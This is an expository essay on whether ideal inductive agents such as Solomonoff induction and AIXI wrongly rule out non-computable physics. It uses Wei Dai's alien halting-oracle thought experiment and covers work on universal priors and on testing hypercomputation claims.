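# Safety consequences of an AI that rules out non-computable physics in advance

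## Non-computable physics and the priors that exclude it

Non-computable physics means physical laws or constants whose predictions no Turing machine can calculate, even with unlimited time and memory. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of calculation by fixed rules. Nobody has confirmed an example of non-computable physics or shown that none exists. The question matters for the theory of artificial agents because Solomonoff induction, a well-known ideal of a learning machine, considers only computable hypotheses. If the world contains non-computable physics, such a learner excludes the true hypothesis in advance.

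The computer engineer Wei Dai (2005) illustrated the difficulty with a story in a mailing-list post, *is induction unformalizable?*. An advanced alien civilization contacts Earth and claims that some fundamental laws of physics are not computable. The aliens also claim to make black boxes that can tell whether any computer program will ever stop. They give Earth a free sample and offer to sell more, but forbid anyone to open a box. Earth's best scientists test the sample in every way they can think of and find nothing wrong with it. But the artificial intelligence in charge of protecting Earth from interstellar fraud blocks the sale. Its prior covers only computable worlds, so it assigns such boxes probability zero and concludes that the sample must have answered correctly by chance.

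The AI may well be doing its clients a favour, since aliens who sell sealed boxes could be lying. What bothers Dai is its reason. With a probability of exactly zero, no run of successes could have changed its mind, whereas people would give in at some point, and he concludes that the formal theory misses part of what we mean by induction. (Whether such an agent would really fall back on chance is doubtful, because duller computable explanations are open to it too.)

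The worry dates back to at least 1958, when the logician Martin Davis asked how anyone could rule out the possibility that extraterrestrial visitors might some day present us with an "oracle" for a non-computable function. *How to acknowledge hypercomputation?*, by Leitsch, Schachner and Svozil, quotes his remark at the start of its discussion of black boxes.

### What no program can do

The Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of instructions. In *Hypercomputation*, Toby Ord describes each instruction as having four parts: the symbol under the head, the symbol to write in its place, the direction to move, and the state to enter next. When no instruction applies, the machine halts, and whatever is on the tape is its output. Despite its simplicity, a Turing machine with enough tape can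 compute anything an ordinary computer can. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine from a description on its tape.

There are more functions from whole numbers to whole numbers than Turing machines, so most of these functions have no machine that computes them. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), the problem originated with Davis in the early 1950s, though most textbooks credit it to Turing.

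No program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine correctly, for every program and input, whether the program halts on that input. Suppose a program H could. We could then use H to write another program, D, which takes the text of a program p and runs H to find out whether p halts when given its own text as input. If H returns "yes", D loops forever, and if H returns "no", D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore halts exactly when H returns that it doesn't, so H is wrong about D. Everything else in the construction of D is routine, so H cannot exist.

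Anyone can confirm that a program halts by running it until it does, but waiting never establishes that a program will run for ever. People can prove that many particular programs run for ever, but no single system of proof can do this for all such programs.

A halting oracle is a device that correctly determines, by whatever means, whether any given program halts. Dai's box would be an example of hypercomputation, the use of a physical process to compute what no Turing machine can. Logic alone does not rule this out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary accelerating Turing machine that takes one moment for its first step, half a moment for the second, a quarter for the third, and so on, completing infinitely many steps in two moments. It writes 0 on an answer square, simulates the program, and changes the 0 to 1 if the program halts. After two moments, the square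 holds the right answer. Whether anything in nature could behave this way is a question for physics.

An oracle would not eliminate non-computability. The same diagonal proof applies to programs that can consult the oracle, so the oracle cannot solve the halting problem for those programs.

The busy beaver function, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, illustrates what a halting oracle could compute. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any halting Turing machine with n states and two symbols takes when started on a blank tape. For n from one to five, the values are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. A program that could compute BB(n), or even an upper bound on it, could solve the halting problem for blank tapes, which is as hard as the general problem. It would run a machine for that many steps, and if the machine had not halted by then, it never would. So no program can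 compute BB, which eventually outgrows every computable function. With a halting oracle, one could compute any value by asking which machines halt, running those, and noting the longest run.

Chaitin's Omega packs the same information into one number. Gregory Chaitin defined it as the probability that a program halts if a fair coin picks its bits one after another:

$$\Omega = \sum_{p\ \text{halts}} 2^{-|p|}$$

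Here |p| is the length of program p in bits, and no complete program in the programming language may be the beginning of another. Someone who knew the first n bits of Omega could decide the halting problem for all programs of up to n bits. They would run all programs side by side, add $2^{-|p|}$ to a running total whenever a program p stops, and wait until the total reaches the value of those n bits. Any program of n bits or fewer that is still running will never stop, because adding its $2^{-|p|}$ would carry the total beyond Omega. Leitsch and colleagues report that, for one particular universal computer, programs of 3,484 and 7,780 bits would be enough to decide Goldbach's conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis. The first 7,780 bits of that computer's Omega would therefore settle both.

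The bits of Omega are essentially incompressible, because any program that prints the first n of them must be at least n bits long, minus a fixed constant. Without an oracle, they look like coin tosses. The answers to a list of halting questions can be compressed much further. Ord explains that to find out which of a thousand given programs halt, one only needs to know how many do, a number that fits in ten bits, and can then run them all until that many have stopped.

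In *polarized gamma rays and manifest infinity*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter replaces the aliens' box with a sheet of paper listing a thousand binary digits, supposedly the first thousand of Omega. Humans quickly verify a few digits, then a few more over generations. Although the infinite sequence is non-computable, a thousand digits are a finite object, so there is a program that simply prints them.

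### Two theses under one name

Non-computable functions provably exist, but whether any of them occur in nature is a separate question. Writers on the subject often conflate the two because they use the name "Church-Turing thesis" for very different claims.

In 1936, Alonzo Church and Turing proposed that a Turing machine can calculate anything a person can calculate with a rule-based method. Such a method consists of finitely many exact instructions, finishes in finitely many steps, and requires only paper, pencil and patience, with no insight. The thesis is about human calculation (a "computer" in 1936 was a human clerk) and puts no limit on what a molecule or an alien device might do.

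The physical Church-Turing thesis rules out non-computable physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on proposals that David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram made independently in 1985, states it as the claim that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any desired accuracy. The encyclopedia calls the truth of this an open question. It also warns that the thesis gets no support from the fact that Church, Turing and others defined computability in very different ways and arrived at the same set of functions. That agreement is good evidence for the original Church-Turing thesis, which is about what a person can work out by rote, but it isn't evidence about physics because all of them were analysing rote human calculation.

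Even specialists conflate the two theses. Rathmanner and Hutter, in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), first state the thesis about humans who follow a fixed procedure, and a few lines later write that calculable laws determine every particle interaction, so the outcome of any larger system is computable. That may be a fair description of current physical models, but it does not follow from the thesis about humans. The case for it has to come from physics, and Müller says in *Law without law* (2017) that experience and a variety of arguments support the physical thesis.

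A prior over computable worlds can include random ones. A fair coin tossed forever will almost surely produce a sequence that no program can print, but the law that gives heads a probability of one half at every toss is computable, as Müller points out in the companion paper *Could the physical world be emergent instead of fundamental* (2017). Quantum mechanics also fits within such a prior, as long as a program can calculate its probabilities. The prior excludes worlds whose probabilities are non-computable. Özkural's *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) singles out computable probabilities as the assumption that should be checked against modern physics.

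Non-computable physics need not provide a useful device. Ord imagines a universe that allows arbitrarily fine measurements, in which a mineral forms rods whose length, in some unit, is a non-computable number. If nobody can find out anything else about that number, the rods don't help with any mathematical problem. If theory says that all such rods have the same length, measuring one still lets us predict the others. Measuring a rod computes something mathematicians wanted to know only if the number has a known definition, like that of Omega. In *The Physical Church-Turing Thesis*, Piccinini argues that a process bears on the thesis only if a finite observer can use it to obtain the values of a function, and he finds that no proposed counterexample has yet met this condition. That standard is sensible for deciding whether a device would be useful, but it is too narrow for judging a prior,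 because even a single useless non-computable constant in the laws of nature would put the true world outside the computable ones.

### Bayes' rule and the universal prior

A prior is the set of probabilities that a reasoner gives to hypotheses before seeing the evidence. Bayes' rule then fixes the probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

Suppose a buyer gives the aliens' claim that their box is genuine a prior probability of one in a million, and the only alternative is that the box guesses yes or no at random. A genuine box is certain to answer twenty questions correctly, while a guessing box has about a one in a million chance of doing so. After twenty correct answers, the buyer should therefore think the claim is about 50% likely. If the prior were zero, the probability would stay at zero whatever the box did, because Bayes' rule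 multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the evidence.

The rule does not supply the list of hypotheses or their priors. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a list that seems to leave out nothing a scientist could want: all computer programs. The universal prior M gives a string of data x the probability

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\ \text{begins with}\ x} 2^{-|p|}$$

U is a universal Turing machine, and the sum runs over the programs p that make it print x, possibly followed by more output. Each p ends at the last bit that U needs to read to print x. The weight $2^{-|p|}$ is the chance of producing p by tossing a coin for each bit. A 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand and a 30-bit program about one in a billion, so short programs dominate. Solomonoff induction uses this prior to make predictions. The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x followed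 by a 1. Programs whose output disagrees with the data drop out of the sum.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, shows that M also amounts to a weighted average over computable probability laws, a form closer to physics. (Some of these laws may stop producing data, so their probabilities add up to less than one.) Rathmanner and Hutter give each law ν the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν. A non-computable law has no program, so it has no weight and is left out of the average. This exclusion comes from the choice of which laws to list, not from evidence about nature. Rathmanner and Hutter mention it in half a sentence, remarking that people usually do not consider non-computable hypotheses outside mathematics.

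Expanding the list of hypotheses still leaves some possibilities excluded. Dai considers a prior over programs for a machine with a halting oracle, and notes that it would give probability zero to any device that solves the halting problem for those machines. He had earlier proposed weighting objects by the length of their shortest description in formal set theory. That admits far more, but it still excludes a device that could decide the truth of every set-theoretic statement.

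Sterkenburg distinguishes two readings of M, which assume different theses. Read as a belief about the world, M requires data that come from a computable law, and calling it universal means accepting something like the physical thesis, a stance he finds hard to evaluate. Read as one forecasting method competing with others, M needs only the thesis of 1936, that the methods people can devise are computable, however nature behaves. M should then do nearly as well as any of those methods. Eliezer Yudkowsky defended this second reading in a reply to Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*. The guard AI holds the prior as a belief about the world, so its conclusion about what can exist depends on the physical thesis.

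*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) proposes AIXI as the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. AIXI combines a prior of this kind with decision theory. It considers every computable environment that fits its history of actions and observations, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Like Solomonoff induction, AIXI is non-computable, so no one can build it exactly.

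### Ideal agents and machines that someone could build

The reason is another diagonal argument, from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Given any computable method of prediction, a program can generate a sequence by choosing, at each step, a bit to which the method gives a probability of one half or less. A program generates the sequence, so it is computable, but the method never learns it. A predictor that learns every computable sequence, as M does, therefore cannot be computable.

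The guard AI is in an awkward position as a result. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), shows that a normalized version of M is limit computable, which means that a program can issue a series of estimates that settle on the right value but can never certify that they have settled. A halting oracle is exactly what would supply the certificate. A machine that really calculated with M would thus need the very device that it declares impossible. For AIXI in its usual form even an oracle would not be enough. (Leike opens the chapter with a joke of Hutter's: "I simply keep a few spare halting oracles around.")

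Any machine that could be built would have to approximate M, for instance by capping the number of steps each program may run. Sterkenburg thinks this gives designers little guidance. With a suitable choice of universal machine and caps, any computable method counts as an approximation of M, but no computable method succeeds on all computable sequences, which is the property that made M attractive. A theorem about M or AIXI therefore needs a further argument before it applies to a real system, even one modeled on M.

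Trained language models are even less like ideal agents such as AIXI. Their developers train them to predict text and don't give them an explicit list of physical laws with probabilities, so there is no list that could omit non-computable physics. Some researchers have compared neural networks' bias toward simple functions with Solomonoff's weighting of short programs. Sterkenburg doubts that the comparison explains much, because a computable learner has its own restrictive assumptions, which have to be found by studying that learner. The exclusion discussed here applies to ideal agents and to any system deliberately built to approximate them.

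## Zero probability, tiny probability and hypotheses that cannot be stated

The guard AI in Dai's story gives halting oracles a probability of zero. A second agent might give them a tiny prior, and a third might be unable to state the hypothesis that they exist. All three would be wary of the aliens at first, but the free sample would affect them differently.

Suppose an agent gives the claim that the box is genuine a prior of $2^{-60}$, about one in a billion billion, and the only alternative is again a box that tosses a coin for each answer. Each correct answer to a yes-or-no question that the agent can check doubles the odds in favour of a genuine box, so after n correct answers they are

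$$2^{-60} \times 2^{n} = 2^{\,n-60}$$

After 50 answers the odds are still about a thousand to one against the box. After 60 they are even, and after 70 they are about a thousand to one in favour. Dai's aliens specify one query per hour, so it takes two and a half days to reach even odds. A smaller nonzero prior only makes the test longer. An agent that started at $2^{-1000}$ would need about six weeks.

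If the agent assigns zero prior probability to the box being genuine, no test can change its mind. It remains certain that the box tosses coins, even after a thousand correct answers in a row. (If it had ruled out coin-tossing too, it could not update at all, because the evidence would have probability zero and Bayes' rule would divide by zero.) But this agent can still state the hypothesis it rejects. It can work out that those answers are $2^{1000}$ times more likely if the box is genuine than if it tosses coins, and a designer who noticed this could replace the zero prior with a positive one.

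An agent that can describe a box only by how often it answers yes will learn that frequency very accurately. But it cannot express the hypothesis that the answers are correct, so it assigns that hypothesis no probability, not even zero. It cannot distinguish a thousand correct answers from any other thousand with the same number of yeses. Its designer could not fix this by adjusting a probability and would have to give the agent a richer language.

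### What the universal prior leaves out

The universal prior M assigns probabilities to strings of data, not to sentences such as "halting oracles exist". Every finite string has positive probability, including any finite run of answers from a supposed oracle. This is because some program, c bits long, makes the universal machine U copy all further input to its output. Appending an n-bit string x to this program gives a program that prints x, so M(x) is at least $2^{-(n+c)}$.

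Infinite sequences are another matter. The probability of a whole sequence ω is the limit of the probabilities of its longer and longer beginnings:

$$M(\omega) = \lim_{n\to\infty} M(\omega_1\omega_2\ldots\omega_n)$$

This limit is positive if ω is computable and zero if it isn't. *On empirical meaning of randomness with respect to a real parameter* (2008) uses a single non-computable sequence as its simplest example of a set with universal probability zero. No computer has a positive chance of producing that sequence, even if it can toss coins as it runs.

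The short half of the proof is that if a program q prints ω, it contributes at least $2^{-|q|}$ to the probability of every beginning of ω, so the limit is at least $2^{-|q|}$.

For the other half, suppose the limit is some positive number a. To find a program that prints ω, we use the fact that a program can approach M(x) from below by running all programs side by side and adding the weight of each one that prints x. If M(x) is greater than some number r, this running total will eventually exceed r.

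1. Choose a fraction r that is less than a but more than half of a.
2. The probabilities of the beginnings of ω fall towards a, which is less than 2r. So some beginning, say the first N bits, has a probability below 2r.
3. Consider all the ways of continuing those N bits to some greater length n. Their probabilities add up to less than 2r, so at most one of them can exceed r.
4. The true continuation does exceed r, because its probability never drops below a.
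5. A program that contains r and the first N bits can therefore run the approximation on every continuation until one of them passes r. That one is the beginning of ω, and the program can do this for any n.

So ω is computable, and a non-computable sequence must have a limit of zero.

Suppose we list all programs in a fixed order and ask the aliens' box about each in turn. The correct answers form one non-computable sequence, so M gives probability zero to the box being right about all of them. But M gives a positive probability to the box being right about the first trillion programs, or any other finite number. A customer could finish testing a warranty only if it covered finitely many answers, so M gives any such warranty a positive probability of holding.

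M gives some probability to the data being non-computable, because its mixture includes the fair coin, but it gives each individual non-computable sequence zero probability. The LessWrong post *Solomonoff induction still works if the universe is uncomputable* points out that no prior can give every infinite sequence a positive probability. At most a hundred sequences can have a probability above 1/100, at most a thousand above 1/1,000, and so on, so the sequences with positive probability can be put in a list. Georg Cantor proved that no list contains all infinite sequences. People object to M because its list leaves out sequences they can describe in a sentence, such as the correct answers to the halting problem.

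Dai's guard AI announces that oracles cannot exist, but M does not contain that conclusion. M's probability for one infinite sequence of answers has a limit of zero, and somebody has to add the step from that limit to a claim about what exists. In the comments on the LessWrong post, one reader asks how a program could express the thought "suppose the world is non-computable", which any human can have. The reply is that GPT-4 can state it too. The reader objects that a Solomonoff inductor does not deal in English statements, which seems right. Some of its programs print that sentence, but their weights measure how well they predict data, whatever the sentence means. M therefore does not represent the hypothesis that an oracle exists, although it can represent the observable consequences up to any finite length.

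### Whether a larger prior would close the gap

One repair is to reserve a little probability, perhaps $2^{-60}$, for laws that use a halting oracle and leave the rest to M. This is mathematically possible because such laws can also be listed. Dai objects that the same problem returns one level up, whatever type of machine C the prior uses. No program for C solves the halting problem for C, so a prior over C's programs gives zero probability to a device that does, although people would think such a device merely very unlikely. The mathematics is sound, but the claim that this probability should be above zero rests on intuition, and someone who feels no need to leave room for the more powerful device can stop at C.

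Dai's set-theoretic measure was meant to cover every level of the oracle hierarchy at once. Formal set theory can define halting oracles, oracles for machines with halting oracles, and much else. Each description of an object adds $n^{-l}$ to the object's weight, where n is the number of symbols in the alphabet and l is the length of the description. But Alfred Tarski proved that no sufficiently strong formal language can define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it could also express "this sentence is not true", which would be true exactly if it wasn't. A device that decided every set-theoretic statement would therefore have no finite description in set theory, and the measure would assign it zero weight.

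In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* (2012), Dai applied this reasoning to a version of Solomonoff induction based on second-order logic, which can express statements about objects and about all collections of them. If aliens offered a device that recognised the truths of that logic, this version would again assign probability zero to the device doing so.

Yudkowsky replied that the trouble might lie in the story about the device. He argued that an agent should not assign zero probability to a describable thing having a describable property. If the device is out of reach, the agent should be unable to conceive of it, which makes it an unrepresented hypothesis in the terms used here. He then argued that the device is in fact inconceivable. If it could answer every question about the universe, it could be asked whether the universe makes true the statement that the device answers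 "no" to this very question. Both answers are wrong, so no such device exists and the agent is right to dismiss the aliens' claim.

Dai answered that his device takes questions only about a fixed logic, which is simpler than the universe around it, so the device doesn't have to answer the trick question. Yudkowsky then proposed a substitute that the logic could describe, a device that prints "true" when a sentence holds in every set, with each set treated as a small universe. Dai gave it the sentence "the axioms of set theory are false". If no set is large enough to satisfy the axioms, the sentence holds in every set and the substitute prints "true", while Dai's device prints "false" because the axioms hold for the universe of all sets. Yudkowsky doubted that every set is too small, and both men said they were reaching the edge of their expertise. Dai still wanted to be able to hypothesize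 his own device, and the exchange doesn't show that he couldn't.

Larger priors are also harder to use. Another reader asked what the set-theoretic prior would do with the description "0 if the continuum hypothesis is true, otherwise 1". The continuum hypothesis is a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms neither prove nor refute. Dai said that the description should count towards whichever answer is correct. The prior would then have definite values that perhaps nobody could ever find out, whereas a program can at least approach the values of M. He hoped that a general theory of uncertainty about mathematics would help, and later work on logical induction addressed that problem.

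### The Berry argument

Dai offered a more general argument, named after Berry's paradox, in the 2009 mailing-list discussion. In that paradox, the phrase "the smallest positive integer not definable in under sixty letters" seems to define that integer in under sixty letters. Dai uses the number 3^^^3. In Donald Knuth's notation, 3^3 is 27, 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents made of that many 3s.

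The argument assumes that a universal prior should give a reasonable probability to anything with a short description, computable or not. The probabilities in any candidate prior P add up to at most one, so only finitely many objects can have a probability of 1/3^^^3 or more. Let x be the first of the remaining objects in alphabetical order. Given P, the phrase "the first object with P(x) < 1/3^^^3" is a short description of x, so a universal prior should give x a reasonable probability. P gives it less than 1/3^^^3, so P isn't universal. A long definition of P makes the description of x longer, but nobody could write a definition long enough to justify a probability that low.

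Several readers rejected the premise. One pointed out that Solomonoff induction would not count the phrase as a description of x, because it provides no way to compute x. Another asked why a prior should respect such descriptions. Dai replied by asking how we can rule out a non-computable physics that would let someone build a device that finds x and presents it to us. The Berry argument therefore depends on the same intuition as the story of the aliens, and it will not persuade anyone who thinks that non-computable physics deserves no probability.

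Abram Demski, whose blog post had prompted the discussion, agreed with Dai that a universal prior should allow for non-computable worlds, but he suspected that x was ill-defined. Tarski's remedy for the liar paradox arranges languages in levels, and each level can define truth only for those below it. An object defined by reference to every possible prior would not belong to any level. Dai answered that for any particular well-defined P, x is also well-defined, at most one level above P. The problem arises only when someone tries to speak about all priors at once, and the recipe still works against any particular P that anyone proposes. Demski accepted this, and added that a future solution might leave Dai's paradox unresolved and explain why that is acceptable.

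Demski also asked whether the argument needed the premise about short descriptions. Dai found a version that relies only on dominance, the requirement that P never fall below a rival by more than a fixed factor. For each n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, a rival prior P′ gives probability $1/3^n$ to the first object whose probability under P is less than 1/3^^^n. Otherwise P′ follows P, scaled down to compensate. The ratio of P′ to P on these objects grows without limit, so P fails the dominance requirement.

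This version is close to established theorems. If P is computable, a program can search for these objects, so P′ is computable too. Therefore no computable prior can dominate all the others, as *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (2010) also states. Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* reports a similar failure, with a proof by Hutter, for priors whose values a never-ending program can approach by repeated revision. Hutter's *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors* (2003) compares seven classes of priors in all 49 pairings to see which contain a member that dominates another class.

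M does dominate every prior in its own class, the priors that a program can approach from below. The recipe fails against M because no program can confirm that M(x) is small. The running total for x might still rise. M's probabilities, however, add up to less than one, and *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) proves that this is unavoidable for priors over finite objects. If the probabilities added up to exactly one, a program could wait until its estimates totalled 0.999, after which none of them could rise by more than 0.001. The prior would then be computable, and the recipe would work against it. A program with a halting oracle can find the objects the recipe needs for M too, but the resulting rival belongs one level up, as Dai's argument predicts.

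*Problems I've tried to legibilize*, published by Dai in November 2025, lists problems, mostly about AI risk, that he has tried to make clearer to himself and others. It includes "Solomonoff induction" under problems with specific philosophical and alignment ideas, and links to the 2012 post without restating or revising its arguments.

### The case for leaving it out

According to *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (2024), physicists generally suppose that a powerful enough laptop, given enough information about the present, could compute the future value of anything they can measure. It adds that nobody has ever proposed an experiment on a fully specified closed system whose outcome such a laptop could not compute in advance. This is a reason to give non-computable physics a small prior, but it cannot justify a prior of zero, because people may not have thought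 of the right experiment.

*Solomonoff induction still works if the universe is uncomputable* defends M as a collection of methods of reasoning. It imagines a conversation between Alice, who uses Solomonoff induction, and Bob, a human who has found an orb that he thinks emits the digits of Omega. Bob has calculated the first two digits, and they match. Alice admits that none of her hypotheses predicts that the orb will emit Omega's digits, but she says Bob has no such hypothesis either, because he doesn't know the digits. If he is right about the orb, its output will look random to both of them. This is a good defence of M as a way of predicting digits, but Bob can still ask how likely it is that his orb is genuine, and M doesn't assign a probability to that. The post ends by admitting that it hasn't answered a similar question, how likely it is that the universe contains a halting oracle.

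Schmidhuber allows a wider class of universes. He calls a history of the universe formally describable if a finite program, which may run forever, writes it down and revises each bit only finitely many times. He assumes that our universe and its probabilities are describable in this sense, and says that no physical evidence contradicts the assumption. On his homepage he made the stronger claim that without a program that converges on the probability of the next event, we could not formally specify our universe, let alone write reasonable scientific papers about it.

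Even if this is right, it does not support the exclusion in M, because it allows the halting oracle. Schmidhuber gives the example of a universe whose apparent noise is a list of answers to the halting problem. A program can start with 0 for every answer, run all programs in parallel, and change a program's 0 to 1 if it halts. Each bit changes at most once, so the history is describable, though no program could print it without revisions.

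His argument also seems to require too much of a specification. He proves that no program of this self-correcting kind can determine, for every other such program, whether its output eventually stabilises. Yet his own paper gives an exact definition of the list of programs that do stabilise, in a few lines. A universe whose noise followed that list would fail his test, even though a mathematician would know exactly which universe the definition describes.

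Schmidhuber ultimately prefers a much narrower prior, which penalises universes that take a long time to compute. On that view, even the decay of a neutron follows some short, fast program that nobody has found yet. He justifies the penalty by arguing that whatever computes the universe has limited resources, which assumes that the universe is computed.

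## What could count as evidence of non-computable physics

A common argument holds that an agent with a tiny prior for non-computable physics could never get the evidence it would need to change its mind. People make only finitely many observations, each with finite precision. Every finite record is the output of some program, so a computable law always fits the data as well as a non-computable one does. Chow (2004), in *Re: The Myth of Hypercomputation*, applied this argument to a supposed halting oracle. Whatever the device does, the data fit both a theory on which it works and one on which it doesn't.

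But this argument also works against computable laws. Suppose a law predicts that a detector will click every second forever. After a million clicks, the data fit equally well with a law that predicts a million clicks and then none. Both laws are computable, and we cannot tell from finite data which is true.

Kelly and Schulte (1995), in *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions*, make the issue precise. They imagine a method that reads an endless stream of observations one at a time and outputs "true", "false" or "?" after each. The method doesn't know in advance which stream it will get, so it has to work on every possible one. They distinguish several kinds of success:

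- A method *verifies a hypothesis with certainty* if it eventually outputs "true", after nothing but question marks, exactly when the hypothesis is true.
- It *refutes a hypothesis with certainty* if it eventually outputs "false", after nothing but question marks, exactly when the hypothesis is false.
- It *verifies a hypothesis in the limit* if its verdict settles on "true" exactly when the hypothesis is true. It may change its verdict many times first, and nobody need ever know that it has settled. If the hypothesis is false, the verdict may waver for ever.
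- It *refutes a hypothesis in the limit* if its verdict settles on "false" exactly when the hypothesis is false. If the hypothesis is true, the verdict may waver for ever.

An observer can verify with certainty that the detector will click at some point by waiting until it does. If the claim is instead that it will click every second, a single second without a click refutes it with certainty.

No method, computable or not, can verify with certainty a hypothesis that fixes every observation in advance, as long as each observation could have come out differently. If a method receives the predicted data until it outputs "true", and the next observation then differs from the prediction, the method has endorsed a false hypothesis. Kelly and Schulte credit this argument to the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus. It is the problem of induction, and it gives no reason to treat non-computable laws worse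 than computable ones.

The advantage of computable laws is that a program can refute them with certainty by calculating each prediction, comparing it with the observation, and outputting "false" at the first mismatch. This method doesn't work for a non-computable law, and how much that matters depends on what the law predicts.

### A box that answers only "halts" or "never halts"

Suppose we ask the aliens' box whether each program halts, going through every program in turn. The hypothesis is that all its answers are correct, which means that the sequence of answers is the halting set. Kelly and Schulte prove that a computable method can refute this hypothesis in the limit, but that none can verify it in the limit.

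If the box wrongly answers "never halts", we can expose the mistake by running the program until it stops. Running the program can't expose a wrong "halts", and we may never find a proof that the program doesn't halt, so even a single mistake of this kind could go undetected forever.

Kelly and Schulte deduce from the logical form of the hypothesis that it can be refuted in the limit, but a method for doing so is also easy to construct. The method puts a marker on the first "halts" answer and runs that program, outputting "false" while it waits. When the program halts, the method outputs "true" once and moves the marker to the next "halts" answer. It also runs the programs that supposedly never halt, and if one of them halts, it outputs "false" from then on. If the box is perfect, the marker keeps moving, so the verdict never settles on "false". If a "halts" answer is false, the marker gets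 stuck there and the verdict settles on "false". This would give a customer little reassurance, since the verdict on a perfect box alternates between "true" and "false" forever.

To see why verification in the limit is impossible, suppose that some computable method achieved it. On the correct stream of answers, the method would output only "true" after some stage N. On any other stream, it would output something else at some point after N. A program could then search all possible sequences of answers and eliminate those on which the method outputs anything but "true" after stage N. Since each question has only two possible answers, a finite search would eliminate every continuation of any wrong beginning. Only the correct answers would remain, so the program would have solved the halting problem.

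The same proof covers any hypothesis that predicts a non-computable sequence, not just one about halting, provided each observation has only finitely many possible outcomes. No computable method can verify such a hypothesis in the limit, or refute it with certainty. A method that could refute it with certainty could also verify it in the limit, by outputting "true" until the refutation came.

### A box that must also name the step

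Now suppose the box must give a more detailed answer for each program, either "never halts" or the number of the step at which the program halts. The following derivation is modelled on one of Kelly and Schulte's lemmas, which concerns a different sequence.

If the box says that a program halts at step 5,000, we can check by running the program for 5,000 steps. If it wrongly says "never halts", we will find the mistake when the program eventually halts. So if the box ever gives a false answer, a computable method can eventually prove that it is not always right. The correct answers are still non-computable, because a method for computing them would also solve the halting problem.

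The claim that the box always answers correctly is now like the claim that the detector will click every second, in that nobody can verify it with certainty but a single failure would refute it. The test also eventually exposes any computable imitation that always gives an answer, because such a program must, by the diagonal argument, be wrong about some program. Some imitations will still have survived at any given date, but so will some rivals to an ordinary law.

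"Eventually" may mean a very long time. True step counts can grow as fast as the busy beaver function, so even a box that always answered correctly would soon give numbers that no real computer could check.

The box must also finish each answer. If it prints the step number one digit at a time, a dishonest box could print digits forever and never give a complete answer that somebody could refute. We should expect some loophole like this because each digit comes from a finite list, so the theorem for finitely many outcomes applies. A deadline wouldn't help, because true step counts can have more digits than any computable deadline allows.

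Kelly and Schulte use the same device, adding to each answer a number that helps to check it, to construct a much stranger hypothesis. A computable method can refute it with certainty, but no finite tower of halting oracles, each deciding whether machines that use the one below it halt, could calculate its predictions. Because the method can't calculate the predictions, it sometimes needs later data to tell that earlier data contradicted the hypothesis. Kelly and Schulte admit that the hypothesis is contrived, and leave open whether science has any real use for one like it.

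They also prove that no Bayesian method definable in arithmetic can approach the truth about this hypothesis on every possible data stream. They add in a note that each such method succeeds on a set of streams to which its own prior gives probability one. But that hypothesis is far less computable than the halting set, so the theorem does not show that a Bayesian would be unable to learn about the aliens' box.

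### Testing a sealed box

Leitsch and colleagues consider how a customer could test a sealed box in a limited time. The customer could give it puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as finding values that make a long logical formula true. An ordinary computer can also solve these puzzles, given enough time, so success would show at most that the box is fast. Even that is hard to establish, because claims about efficiency concern how running time grows for puzzles of every size. Interactive proofs, in which the customer asks the box a series of questions, can check answers to harder problems, but these problems are also computable.

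The customer could instead ask for the digits of Omega and apply the usual statistical tests for randomness, but passing them would be weak evidence at best. Leitsch and colleagues mention a commercial device that generates random bits from quantum events, and it ought to pass the same tests even though its bits carry no information about which programs halt. They also raise the possibility of using one hypercomputer to check another, as mathematicians use one program to check a proof produced by another. That only helps if there is some reason to trust the hypercomputer doing the checking.

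Leitsch and colleagues' most promising test for a box said to decide whether programs halt uses problems that people have already solved. The customer collects programs, some that halt and some that don't, preferably with a proof for each. This can catch a false "halts", which running the program cannot. One wrong answer counts against the box. If the box answers everything correctly, and takes no longer when the known proofs are long, they would count this as a sign that it works differently from a computable proof system, but not as verification.

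The box cannot always supply a short proof with its answer, because an undecidable problem has no computable limit on how long the proofs need to be. If it had one, a program could calculate the limit for any given question, list every proof up to that length, and check whether one of them settles the question, which would make the problem decidable.

They conclude that a customer can get only "heuristic information" about the box, because no finite test can establish a property of infinitely many answers. That is true, but Sextus's argument applies just as well to Newton's laws.

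In 2004, several people on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list argued about how much this matters. Timothy Chow proposed the Finite Verification Thesis, which holds that computations people can verify with finite observations and finite resources give a kind of certainty that other computations cannot. Ord (2004), in *Re: The Myth of Hypercomputation*, asked whether Chow would reject the answers of a machine that the most powerful ordinary computers had checked for a thousand years without finding an error. He added that physics that had been stable for just as long might explain how the machine worked.

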